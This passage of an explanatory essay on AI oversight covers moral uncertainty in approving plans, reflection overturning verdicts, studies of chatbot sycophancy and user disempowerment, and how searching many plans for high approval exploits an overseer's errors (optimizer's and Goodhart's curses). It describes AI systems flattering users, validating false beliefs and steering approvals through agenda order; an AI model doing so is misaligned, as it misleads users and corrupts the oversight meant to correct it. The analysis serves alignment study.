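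Suppose she would settle on the first view if she thought it through. Then X was 4 points better than Y by her values, but she approved Y. Her approval diverged from her values even though she had all the facts, did the arithmetic correctly and chose sensibly. When she signed, she thought there was a 60% chance of this happening. She accepted that risk because wrongly approving X would have been a much worse mistake, since X is 25 points worse than Y if wildlife counts.

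### Following the likeliest view

A simpler rule is to act on whichever view one finds most likely. The official would then choose plan X, since she thinks the residents-only view is more likely. If she turns out to hold that view, she will have chosen the better plan. But the rule ignores how much is at stake on the other view. She would still choose X if it scored −20,000 on that view, even though she thinks the view is 40% likely to be right.

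The rule's result also depends on how she divides up the views. Suppose she realizes that "residents only" covers two positions, one that counts only present residents and one that also counts future residents. She finds them equally likely, and X is better on both. She now has three views, with credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The most likely is the one that counts wildlife, so under the rule she approves Y, although she is as confident as before that X is better.

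Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended a version of the rule, proposed counting two views as one only if a person is certain that the two will never disagree about what to do. But serious moral views come in many versions that disagree somewhere. MacAskill and colleagues reply that almost everyone would then have a tiny credence in even their favourite view. They imagine someone with a credence of 2% in one view and 1% in each of 98 versions of its rival. She would have to follow the first view, despite her total credence of 98% in versions of the rival. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Gustafsson gave up the rule in 2022 because, over a series of choices, it can lead a person to do worse in expectation than she could have done, according to every view she takes seriously.

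She could instead choose the plan most likely to be right, adding up the probabilities of all the views that favour it. This gives X however she divides the views, because 0.3 and 0.3 still make 0.6. But it still treats a small mistake the same as a terrible one.

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness has the opposite weakness, since a view she finds very unlikely can take over the decision. If she were 99% sure of a view on which X is better by 4 points, and gave 1% to a view on which X is worse by 1,000, she would have to choose Y:

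0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −6.04

Many people find this fanatical. One could ignore very small credences, but then the result depends on the cutoff one chooses and, again, on how one divides the views.

### How much is a point worth?

The calculation assumes that a point on one view is worth the same as a point on the other. Moral views have no common unit, and critics such as Brian Hedden think this is fatal to any rule that weighs stakes across views.

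Both views in this example count residents, so a fairly natural way to compare them is to assume that residents matter equally on both and that the second view adds wildlife. X is then worth 10 points to residents on either view, and its score of −20 on the second view means that it harms wildlife by 30 points. Y is worth 6 points to residents and harms wildlife by 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as finding common ground between the views, and notes that it offers little help with views that share less, such as utilitarianism and Kantianism.

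Even here, she could see the second view differently. Perhaps it doesn't add concern for wildlife but spreads the same amount of concern more thinly, so that residents matter less. MacAskill and colleagues raise a similar puzzle about prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. One can describe it as utilitarianism with extra concern for the worse-off or with reduced concern for the better-off, and its rankings of options are the same either way. If the official adopts the second description of the wildlife view, she has to scale its scores down. Plan Y keeps its lead only if a point on that view is worth more than 0.24 of a point on the first:

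0.6 × 4 = 2.4 in favour of X

0.4 × 25 × 0.24 = 2.4 in favour of Y

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the distance between the best and worst options as equal on every view. With only X and Y available, the better plan gets 1 and the worse plan 0 on each view, so X wins with 0.6 to Y's 0.4. Now add a third plan, which turns the town into a marsh and scores −90 on the first view and −20 on the second. This widens the range of the first view so much that the 4 points between X and Y shrink to 0.04. X still scores 0.6, but Y rises to 0.976, so under this rule the official should now approve Y. The rule is a poor guide because adding an option nobody would choose can reverse the result, which is a particular problem when an AI writes the list of options.

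MacAskill and colleagues use a different method when views have no common scale. They rescale each view's scores to have the same spread across all possible options, not just the available ones. This avoids the problem in the marsh example, but someone has to decide how much each possible option counts towards the spread, and that choice may be arbitrary.

The official could therefore accept both credences and all the scores within each view, and still approve a different plan depending on how she compares the views. She may also be unsure how to compare them. Brian Weatherson argues that this leads to a regress, because she would need a rule for choosing between rules, and then another for choosing between those. MacAskill and colleagues answer that people run out of doubts after a few levels. That seems true of people, though it may only mean that they stop thinking about the question.

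### Is the hedge what she values?

One could object that the two-plan case shows no gap between the official's approval and her values. She was unsure, wanted a plan that would be tolerable whichever view was right, and got one, so plan Y is what she values in her situation. A barrier that was a good bet when she signed was the right choice by her values even if it later jammed. Likewise, it seems unfair to judge plan Y by a conclusion she hadn't reached.

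But with the barrier she was unsure what would happen and knew from her values how bad each result would be, whereas with the plans she is unsure which standard to judge by. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, holds that the rational choice for a person depends on her beliefs about the value of her options. The value itself need not depend on those beliefs. If the official's credence in the first view falls from 0.9 to 0.6, it becomes rational for her to approve Y instead of X, but the herons matter as much as before.

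An overseer's approval diverges most clearly from the overseer's values when the sensible choice isn't the best one on any view the overseer finds plausible. In a case from MacAskill and colleagues, a doctor called Susan has one dose of a drug and two dying patients, a human and a chimpanzee. The whole dose would restore the human to a welfare level of 50 or the chimpanzee to 100. Splitting it would bring each to 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare doesn't matter and that it matters as much as a human's.

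| | Only the human counts | Both count equally | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the human | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to the chimpanzee | 0 | 100 | 50 |

She should split the dose, although she is certain that this isn't the best thing to do. The choice doesn't express what she values, because her values would then have to rank the split first. She thinks that one of the two views is right, and neither view ranks the split first.

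MacAskill and colleagues also imagine that for $5 Susan could get a letter from her future self, who has thought about chimpanzees for years and explains her conclusion. It seems obvious that she should buy the letter and then act on it. Someone who valued the split for its own sake would have no use for it. The official is in the same position. If she could find out which view is right before signing, she would choose X in the first case and Y in the second, for an expected score of

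0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8

This is 2.4 points more than she can expect from approving Y now, so she should be willing to give up as much as 2.4 points to find out what she values. Plan Y is a compromise she accepts while she is unsure.

The objection succeeds against some overseers. An official might believe that public servants should never impose a plan that a reasonable person could find appalling, whatever they privately conclude about wildlife. Caution is one of her own standards, so she would still approve Y after making up her mind about wildlife. The objection also succeeds if a person's values are just whatever she is now inclined to favour, because she has no further standard to be unsure about.

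Some philosophers, including Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, deny that hedging is reasonable. They argue that what a person ought to do depends on which moral principles are true, not on how confident she is in them. Weatherson thinks that someone who hedges cares about rightness as such, when she ought to care about the herons or the residents. But a person can care about both rightness and the herons, and while she is unsure whether herons matter, she can hardly work out from her concern for them how much to give up for their sake. If Weatherson and Harman are right and the first view is true, the overseer's approval of Y was an ordinary mistake rather than a reasonable one, but it still diverged from the standard she was trying to meet.

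### What her signature leaves out

The official would sign off on plan Y in any of three cases, so her signature doesn't show whether she is convinced or hedging. She might be certain that wildlife counts in full, certain that it counts only 0.4 times that much, or unsure whether it counts in full or not at all.

A system that learns only from such verdicts could easily mistake her hedge for a value. Suppose it scores each plan by multiplying the effect on wildlife by a fixed weight and adding the effect on residents. With a weight of 0.4, it scores X at 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −2 and Y at 6 − 0.4 × 1 = 5.6, which are exactly her expected scores. It could predict her choice between any two finished plans, but she thinks the weight is either 0 or 1, not 0.4.

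The difference appears when she can postpone the decision. Suppose a third option delays it for a year and loses 1 point on either view, and she expects to have made up her mind by then.

| What the official thinks | Approving Y now | Waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife certainly counts in full | 5 | 4 |
| Wildlife certainly counts at 0.4 | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| Wildlife counts either in full or not at all | 5.6 | 7 |

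Only the official who is unsure should wait. A system that has learned the fixed weight would score waiting at 4.6 and advise against it, because it models her values as settled. If she later adopts the first view, the system will keep protecting the mudflats until it has enough new verdicts to correct it. Developers could have found the mistake by asking her whether to wait, as well as asking her to compare finished plans.

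Making the AI uncertain about the official's values doesn't solve this by itself. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) describes assistance games, a family of models associated with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which the AI has incomplete information about people's preferences and must account for that. In this case, the official is uncertain about her values too. If the AI considered only her two views and assumed that she knew which was hers, it would conclude with certainty from her choice of Y that she counts wildlife, even though she thinks she probably doesn't.

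An AI could instead keep the views separate. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) describes an agent that assigns a credence to each of several choiceworthiness functions and looks for a compromise between them instead of maximizing a single reward. But the AI would need to know the official's credences. Her signature on plan Y shows only that her credence in the first view is below about 0.86, and even that assumes she is maximizing expected choiceworthiness.

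### Recording the doubt

Developers could ask the official for her credences. A rough figure is often enough, since 0.5 and 0.7 both lead to Y. But people tend to be too sure of themselves. In research that MacAskill and colleagues cite, people who said they were 98% certain were wrong about 30% of the time. Those questions had known answers, so perfect oversight might have supplied the facts people lacked. However, nobody can check the official's credence about herons against a record of how often she has been right about such things. If she says 0.9 when 0.7 would be reasonable, the calculation gives X instead of Y. Developers would also need to know which views she has in mind and how she compares their stakes, and few people could tell them.

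They could also let her abstain, which would at least stop a doubtful verdict from entering the training data as a firm one. But a blank form doesn't show whether she was torn between two views, had no preference or hadn't read the file, and it leaves out that she would choose Y if she had to. If the town then does nothing, and doing nothing scores 0 on both views, she has given up an expected 5.6 points to avoid committing herself. Across many overseers, most of the verdicts would come from people who are sure, and they may be wrong. It would probably be better to let her sign for plan Y and note that she is unsure about the wildlife, which records both her decision and her doubt, as long as the training method can use the note.

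The remaining option is to prefer plans that she can reverse, such as one that builds the homes now and leaves the mudflats alone until she has thought some more. This preserves her chance to act on whatever she concludes. Its value depends on how reliable her thinking is, as well as on whether reflection would settle the question at all. If her conclusion would certainly be correct, waiting is worth up to 2.4 points. If it has a 90% chance of being correct whichever view is right, waiting is worth only 1.16:

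0.6 × 0.9 × 4 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 25 = 1.16

Below about 81% reliability, it is worth nothing for this decision, because she should approve Y whatever she concludes. MacAskill and colleagues find the same pattern for a foundation that has $10 million and is choosing between bed nets and better conditions for hens. Using credences they made up for the example, the foundation should pay up to $2.3 million for moral research that is 90% reliable, and nothing for research that is 70% reliable.

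Waiting is also worse on some views than on others. If the delay leaves families in bad housing, the residents-only view counts that fully against waiting, so a general preference for reversible plans isn't neutral between the views she is choosing between. A plan that is reversible in principle can also be hard to reverse in practice. Once people have moved into the new homes and got used to the herons, she may find that nobody will let her build the marina.

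## When reflection overturns an approval

Reflective disagreement is a conflict between the verdict a person gives now and the verdict she would give after more thought about the same facts. For example, an official might have no doubts when she approves a plan, but would reject it if she spent another week with the same file.

Reflection overturns an overseer's approval of a new quay if rereading the file would have changed her mind, even if she never rereads it. A change of mind doesn't count if it happens because the quay has flooded the road, or because she has lived beside the promenade for fifteen years. A conflict between her approval and her judgment on reflection doesn't by itself show that the approval was a mistake, since more thought can change her values as well as correct her errors.

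### Correcting an error or replacing a value

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes eight people whose present attitudes seem open to correction. Only one of them, Alfred, is simply wrong about how to get what he wants. He wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot that aliens built as a prank. Perfect oversight would correct his mistake if the AI knew about the aliens. Carlsmith thinks the other seven cases are messier.

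One way to classify cases where reflection overturns an approval is by whether the overseer already accepted a standard by which the approval was wrong. If they did, reflection corrects an error, but if the standard is new to them, reflection replaces one of their values.

A boulder has trapped Ernesto, who will die unless he cuts off his own hand. He can't bear to do it, but if he could think calmly, he would want himself to. His refusal is probably an error. Before the accident he would have said he'd rather lose a hand than his life, and his fear of the knife gives him no reason to change that answer. Carlsmith asks why calm judgment should count for more than judgment under strong emotion. In Ernesto's case, it counts for more because it matches what he already believed before the accident. If he had always thought that life with one hand wasn't worth living, calm reflection that changed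 his mind would be replacing one of his values rather than correcting an error.

Denny knows that giving $10,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation would save several lives on average, but he is inclined to buy a grand piano. If he vividly imagined what saving those lives means, he would give the money away. He may already have thought that the lives mattered more but felt little when he read the number, much as a 1% chance of a flooded hospital can feel like nothing. In that case, imagining the lives corrects an error. But if he had thought it through and concluded that he was entitled to the piano, imagining them changes his values. Vividness is also an unreliable way to correct errors, since a handsome drawing led the official to sign the promenade plan. Denny could just as well picture thirty years of evenings at the piano. To compare the options fairly, he would have to imagine both equally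 vividly, and it's hard to tell when he has done so.

Giovanni thinks that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy the suit instead of paying to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. These views can't all be true, and he can discover his error without adding anything to his values. But logic alone doesn't settle which view he should drop. In Carlsmith's version he drops the third and can go on buying suits, but someone else might drop the second and give the money away. Francene has a similar choice about her holidays. She prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. She can break the circle by giving up any one of these preferences, and each choice leaves her with a different favourite city. So reflection corrects the inconsistency, but the way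 a person resolves it may be a new commitment.

Harriet has a sadistic desire for a colleague to fail and suffer, and wishes she didn't. Carlsmith asks why the wish should take priority over the desire, when both are just desires. Watson's example of the squash player suggests an answer. If Harriet sees nothing good in her colleague's suffering, then she errs by her own standards when she approves a plan because it would humiliate him. But a wish to be rid of a desire isn't always the better guide. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery, believes that this is wrong, and blames himself for being too weak to turn Jim in. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett used the case in 1974 to show that sympathy can be sounder than conscience. If reflection had strengthened Huck's conscience at the expense of his sympathy, it would have made him a worse person.

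Betty feels passionately about a cause. If she knew that the feeling came from wanting to impress her friend Beatrice and to fit in with her peers, she would reject it. Perfect oversight might not help her, because it covers what the AI knows about a plan, and she is missing a fact about herself. If she only ever cared about impressing Beatrice, her reversal corrects an error. But many lasting commitments begin like this. Carlsmith notes that people grow attached to whichever home town they happen to have. Suppose the official first took up the boatyard because a friend worked there, and has since come to care about working rivers. If she gave up the boatyard merely because she learned how her interest began, she would be discarding a value. She could ask herself whether she would still care if the friend moved away.

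### Approval in the moment and regret afterwards

These people are imaginary, and Carlsmith stipulates what each would think on reflection. Evidence about real reversals is harder to get, because developers usually record a person's verdict only once. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such reversals in conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic.

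They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions conflict with her values. In their example, which resembles the riverside one, someone has to decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might mislead her into believing that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might instead pressure her, without her noticing, into the view that economic needs override everything else. Or she might keep her own view but submit a public comment, drafted by the AI at her request, that doesn't express it.

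A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured potential, or whether a conversation was the kind that could lead to one of these distortions. They took 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and a larger Claude model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". A conversation had severe potential for distorting reality if, for example, the AI confirmed a delusion. It had severe potential for distorting value judgements if the user systematically handed moral judgement to the AI, and for distorting actions if the user handed over many decisions in different parts of life.

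| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | 1 in 2,100 | None detected |
| Action | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

The figures for severe potential come from Anthropic's summary of the research. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. These are rough estimates. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale this counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe". Distortion probably happened more often than the conversations show, since someone who regrets a message may never go back to tell the chatbot.

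Sharma and colleagues looked at how users rated such conversations in a separate sample of over 500,000 that had received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions had a higher share of thumbs-ups than the baseline. But the share was substantially below the baseline where there were signs that a user's value judgements or actions had actually been distorted. Some users in the larger sample had sent messages that the AI drafted and then written things like "it wasn't me".

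The study compares different conversations and doesn't follow anyone from approval to regret. It therefore doesn't show that many people approved at first and changed their minds on reflection, although the results look like that. The researchers often identified distorted judgements and actions by the user's expressions of regret, so it isn't surprising that these users pressed thumbs-down. Many users also had new facts by the time they complained, such as that the person they had written to had blocked them, so their regret may be hindsight about how the message turned out rather than a second opinion on the message itself.

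People who leave feedback may also be unusual, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. Both assumptions of perfect oversight fail in these conversations, because many of the users had false beliefs and the AI often flattered them. When the AI risked distorting reality, it most often did so by validating what users already thought. Users who had come to believe something false as a result still rated their conversations above the baseline. Most of those who had acted on such beliefs expressed continued belief instead of regret, so they repeated the mistake in their later judgments.

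Sharma and colleagues suggest another explanation for the high ratings: people may have a robust desire to defer. They don't regard deference as harmful in itself. In one of their invented test conversations, someone has a report due and laundry to do, hasn't eaten lunch by one in the afternoon, and asks the AI to just decide for them. One answer tells them to stop and eat, then work for 45 minutes. Another gives much the same advice but leaves the decision to them. The researchers' grader counted the first as supporting disempowerment, and a reward model scored it higher. The higher score may well have been right, since a hungry person could still be glad of the instruction after a month's reflection. If so, the high rating reflects what they value. Someone who lets an AI decide whether to leave a marriage might not be glad of it later, but a thumbs-up given at the time wouldn't distinguish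 the two cases.

This also doesn't mean that training must amplify the pattern. The researchers generated 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Selecting answers by the score of a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones did not substantially change the share of disempowering answers.

### Thinking it over with a flatterer

A controlled experiment can separate the effect of flattery from differences between users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 people to recall a real quarrel and discuss it over eight rounds with an AI that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Afterwards, on scales from 1 to 7, those who had talked to the flattering AI rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to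 apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and said they were more likely to use it again.

In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined being in a quarrel where an online community had judged them in the wrong, then read a single reply. The effects were larger, perhaps because people have firmer opinions about their own quarrels. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI rather than a person did not significantly change how much it swayed them.

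Flattery breaks the assumption that nobody manipulates the overseer, so the experiments can't show how often honest advice would lead to a bad approval. They also had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. The one-point difference therefore combines the effect of flattery with the effect of criticism. Cheng and colleagues also didn't ask participants for a second verdict weeks later.

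The live experiment is still informative about reflection, because both groups spent eight rounds thinking about an event they had lived through and ended up with different opinions of it. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may partly explain the difference. Even so, participants often described the flattering AI as objective or fair. Advice can have this effect without containing any falsehood. An adviser who discusses the promenade with the official for a week and never brings up the boatyard could leave her more confident but no wiser.

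### Why should the later verdict win?

If people can think for longer and end up further from the truth, a later verdict doesn't deserve trust just because more thought went into it or because it came last. If the official rejects the promenade after a week and approves it again after a month, her third verdict isn't the best one merely because she stopped there.

A better argument is that the later verdict usually takes more into account. On Thursday the official had the road and the drawing in mind. A week later she has considered both of these and the boatyard too. She can tell her earlier self what she overlooked, and her earlier self has no comparable reply. (This is less convincing if she has since forgotten what impressed her on Thursday.)

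An overseer may also defer to the verdict she would reach on reflection. People ask what they would think if they understood a situation better or weren't so angry, and Carlsmith counts such questions as part of ordinary ethical thinking. The doctor who would pay $5 for a letter from her future self defers to a conclusion she hasn't heard because she imagines that this self has thought carefully for years. She wouldn't pay if she learned that her future self had spent those years in a cult.

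Reflection can also produce excuses. In his autobiography, Benjamin Franklin recalls that he had given up eating animals on principle, but was tempted by the smell of cod frying on a ship. He remembered seeing smaller fish in the cod's stomachs, reasoned that if fish ate one another he might as well eat them, and dined heartily. Franklin was amused to recognize this as an excuse, but many people in his position would have mistaken it for an insight.

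Careful thought can mislead even someone who isn't looking for an excuse. In *Introspecting about Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues let students choose a poster to take home, after asking some of them to analyse why they liked or disliked each one. Those students tended to choose different posters from the rest, and were less satisfied with them a few weeks later. The experiment comes fairly close to perfect oversight, since the students could see the posters and the outcome didn't depend on misleading them about what they were choosing. One explanation is that people give too much weight to whatever is easiest to put into words. An official who has to write a justification might come to favour the homes because she can count them. But choosing a poster is a minor decision, and being satisfied with a choice isn't the same as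 having chosen by one's values.

The hardest cases are those where reflection changes the person. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors. An altruist might learn that the book would convert them too, and that they would afterwards say it had opened their eyes. They could predict this perfectly and still not know whether to read it. A method of persuasion that would have worked for any message is a bad sign, as with an orator who can talk people into anything. But people would also have grown attached to a different home town if they had come from one, and that doesn't make their attachment suspect. A corrupting book, meanwhile, might work only because of what it says. The reader's later approval doesn't establish that they should have read the book, just as Bob's approval wasn't good evidence once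 the AI had turned him into a conspiracy theorist.

A more useful test is whether the earlier self would have accepted the later self's objection. If someone had told the official on Thursday that she was basing her decision on a drawing, she would have agreed that she shouldn't. Her later verdict is therefore better by a standard she already held when she signed. Excuses can also pass this test, because an argument that tempts her a week later might have tempted her on Thursday too. To catch them, she can ask whether she would accept the same argument for a conclusion she disliked. Franklin's argument, for example, would also justify eating cannibals, a conclusion he would presumably have rejected.

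Reflection can no longer test an approval against the overseer's values once it has replaced one of those values. If reflection turns an altruist into an egoist, each self rejects the other's reasons, so the later verdict has no special authority. As with anyone whose values change with age, somebody has to decide how much weight to give each self.

### People who have all reflected and still disagree

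Suppose the official reflects well and chooses the boatyard, while her deputy, who has studied the same file for just as long, chooses the homes. Neither can find a mistake in the other's reasoning. More information won't resolve their disagreement, and more thought may not either.

In a later essay, *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith considers how much such differences could matter. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, has argued that human values are fragile, meaning that if a very powerful AI pursued something only slightly different from what people value, the result would contain almost nothing they care about. Carlsmith asks why the same wouldn't apply between people. If two people's values differ slightly even after reflection, a world that one of them shaped without limit might be nearly worthless to the other. Anyone who accepts the argument about AI needs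 a reason to think people are different, such as that their values would converge.

How much a disagreement costs depends on the form of the values as well as on how far apart they are. Suppose 100 metres of river frontage can go to boats or homes. The official gives 0.51 points to each metre of boats and 0.49 to each metre of homes, and her deputy does the reverse. If she decided alone, boats would get everything, and if he did, homes would. Yet by her own count his plan is worth 49 points and hers 51, so she would lose very little. Now suppose that she thinks a town needs both, and multiplies the two lengths instead of adding them:

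an even split: 50 × 50 = 2,500

her deputy's plan: 0 × 100 = 0

In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought argue that the value of the future may behave more like the product of several factors than their sum. If so, a society could do well in most respects and still lose most of that value through one moral mistake.

Their companion essay, *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), asks whether people would come to agree on what is good and be motivated to pursue it. They think it unlikely that most would. If nothing is good independently of people's attitudes, there is little reason to expect everyone to reach the same conclusions on reflection. If some things are, people could recognise them and still not care enough to act. Today's agreement is weak evidence that people's values will converge, because people with very different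 aims all find health, safety and money useful. They might disagree more once they had plenty of these.

Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in bargaining. With an even split of the frontage, the official gets her maximum of 2,500, while her deputy gets

0.51 × 50 + 0.49 × 50 = 50

out of the 51 points he would get from homes alone. Neither had to persuade the other of anything. Bargains are harder when one side objects to what the other does with its share, and threats can make everyone worse off.

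The official acts for the town, however. No matter how wise she is, her verdict could survive any amount of reflection and still differ from what most residents would conclude after thinking just as hard. Her own values may partly solve this problem if she believes that a public servant should carry out what residents want even where she would choose otherwise. She can then approve the homes while preferring the boatyard, and a system that learned from her approval would be learning what she thinks the residents want.

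She would still have to work out what residents want when they disagree, though some plans are easy to rule out. Carlsmith observes that a person could develop in many directions on reflection, but that almost none of the people they might become would devote their resources to eating bricks. Residents who disagree about boats will nearly all agree not to flood the hospital. This agreement helps her reject the worst plans, but it doesn't help her choose between boats and homes.

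Sometimes no group ranking exists. Suppose a council of three replaces the official, and each member has reflected and reached a consistent view.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor 1 | Promenade | Boatyard | Homes |
| Councillor 2 | Boatyard | Homes | Promenade |
| Councillor 3 | Homes | Promenade | Boatyard |

Two of the three prefer the promenade to the boatyard, two prefer the boatyard to the homes, and two prefer the homes to the promenade. The council therefore has circular preferences like Francene's, although none of its members does. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in the eighteenth century. If the council votes on two plans and then puts the winner against the third, the plan it considers last always wins. An AI that drew up the agenda could therefore get any of the three approved without telling the councillors anything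 false. Even an AI with no favourite would determine the result, because it has to put the plans in some order.

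## What happens when plans are selected for approval

An AI can decide what a council approves just by setting the order of its votes, and an AI that chooses which plans an overseer sees has even more influence. Suppose the riverside official reads five plans from five firms. She may overrate one of them a little, but that would change the result much only by coincidence. Now suppose an AI drafts a million plans, predicts how she would rate each one, and shows her the plan with the highest predicted rating. That plan probably came first partly because it is good and partly because she overrates it.

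### The best of a million

Suppose a plan's approval score A is its value V, by the official's own standards, plus an error E:

A = V + E

An average plan scores 0 on all three. V and E are independent and follow normal distributions, or bell curves, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1 for V and 0.5 for E. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is then 1 for V and 0.25 for E, so it is 1.25 for A. Value accounts for 1 part in 1.25 of the variation in approval, and the expected value of a plan with score A is

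A × 1 / 1.25 = 0.8A

The highest of 100 random draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 is 2.508 on average, and the highest of a million is 4.864. Multiplying these figures by the standard deviation of A, which is √1.25 or about 1.118, gives the winning plan's average approval. The plan's expected value is 0.8 times that.

| Plans searched | Winner's approval | Winner's value | Error |
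|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.44 | 4.35 | 1.09 |

Both the error and the value nearly double when the number of plans rises from 100 to a million. An official who judged perfectly would get a value of 4.86 from the million plans, so this official's errors lower the value she gets by only about half a point. The plan she picks will be worth less than she expected, but Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* credits Scott Garrabrant with the observation that picking the highest score is still the best strategy in cases like this.

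This disappointment is called the optimizer's curse. Even if an agent is as likely to underrate each option as to overrate it, the option it rates highest is probably overrated. Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "Goodhart's curse" for this effect combined with Goodhart's law. An AI that searches hard for high scores on a proxy will tend to find the places where the proxy overstates what people care about. The curse is mild when the errors are independent and normally distributed with equal spread.

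### Plans that are hard to judge

The curse is worse when some options are harder to judge than others. In an example from Arbital, five actions are each worth $10, and estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. Five others each lose $20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The action with the highest estimate is one of the losing ones about nine times out of ten.

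The same thing could happen with the riverside. Suppose 1% of the AI's plans are strange, such as one that puts half the town on rafts. These plans are as good on average as the others, but the official has never seen anything like them, and her errors in judging them have a standard deviation of 5, compared with 0.5 for the others.

| Plans searched | Winner's value, no strange plans | Winner's value, 1% strange plans |
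|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.24 | 1.67 |
| 10,000 | 3.44 | 0.49 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35 | 0.76 |

When the AI drafts a million plans, the one with the highest approval is almost always a strange one, with an approval of nearly 20. The overseer would have done better with an AI that drafted only 100.

If she knew how unreliable her ratings of strange plans were, she could correct for it. Her approval of those plans has a variance of 1 + 25 = 26, so she should divide their scores by 26. The winning strange plan would then score 0.76 and the best ordinary plan 4.35, so she would choose the ordinary one. Arbital describes this kind of correction but warns that it relies on accurate estimates of the errors, and that a wide search would find the plans for which those estimates are wrong. Under perfect oversight she would share the AI's estimates, but an AI that had learned only from her approvals would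 have nothing to check those approvals against.

Rare but enormous errors in approval can remove all the benefit of searching for plans with high approval. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for some heavy-tailed errors, where the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. If such errors are independent of value and their tail is sufficiently heavier than the tail of value, raising the approval a plan must reach eventually brings the average value of the qualifying plans back to the average for all plans. If the errors are independent of value but their tail is light enough, and value has no upper limit, the average value of the qualifying plans instead rises without limit.

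For example, suppose the chance of an error above x is 1 in 2x³ for large x. One plan in 2,000 then has an error above 10, while the chance that a plan's value exceeds 10 is less than 1 in 10²³. Almost any plan with an approval above 10 is therefore an ordinary plan that she has badly overrated. Among a million plans, we should expect one with an error above 79.

Ratings on a fixed scale can't go this wrong because they have a maximum. But Kwa and colleagues point out that limiting a score can misrepresent what matters. If a stock-trading agent's reward has a ceiling and a floor, the agent has no incentive to pursue gains or avoid losses beyond those limits. The official's five-point scale had the same problem because it couldn't reflect the severity of a flooded hospital.

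In 2024, Kwa and colleagues also scored tens of thousands of random or machine-written texts with reward models, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. No person rated anything in these tests, so they are weak evidence about the errors of a human overseer, informed or not. Earlier work had found that optimizing hard against small reward models makes the results worse, which light-tailed errors that are independent of value wouldn't explain. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on value.

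They give an example in which errors average to zero at every level of value and still cause trouble. Plans worth more than 1 or less than −1 get exactly the approval they deserve, while errors about the middling plans in between have a standard deviation of 2. Very high approval is then much more likely to come from a misjudged middling plan than from an excellent one, so a stricter selection ends up with plans worth no more than 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it works out at 1.)

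### How approval and value come apart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can stop tracking a goal. In the simplest, called regressional, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that this is unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is the only one of the four that occurs in the first version of the riverside model.

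Extremal failures occur when the search reaches cases unlike those where people observed the link between proxy and goal. People may have learned a rule that was too simple but accurate enough in the ordinary range, or the relationship itself may change. For instance, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. The strange plans are an example of extremal failure, because the official's judgement could be reliable for every riverside she has ever seen and still fail for a town on rafts.

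In a causal failure, somebody changes the proxy directly, and it stops being correlated with the goal. The official may have found that detailed drawings usually come with sound engineering, because careful firms produce both. If an AI adds detail to every drawing, she can no longer use the detail to judge the engineering. Under perfect oversight she would know this, though a detailed drawing might still impress her.

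The remaining category, adversarial failure, involves another agent with its own goals. A developer who wants towers might learn that the official likes promenades and attach one to every tower. This can work even if she knows exactly why he does it. Manheim and Garrabrant also include cases where the regulator creates the incentive, such as the story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. Training an AI on approval creates this kind of incentive. Even if the AI isn't hostile to the official, searching harder for approval makes the regressional and extremal failures worse.

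### Errors that average out and errors that don't

An obvious way to reduce errors is to ask more than once. This removes noise, which varies from one judgement to the next, but leaves systematic error, which recurs. Suppose the standard deviation of the official's error, 0.5, comes from independent noise of 0.4 and systematic error of 0.3:

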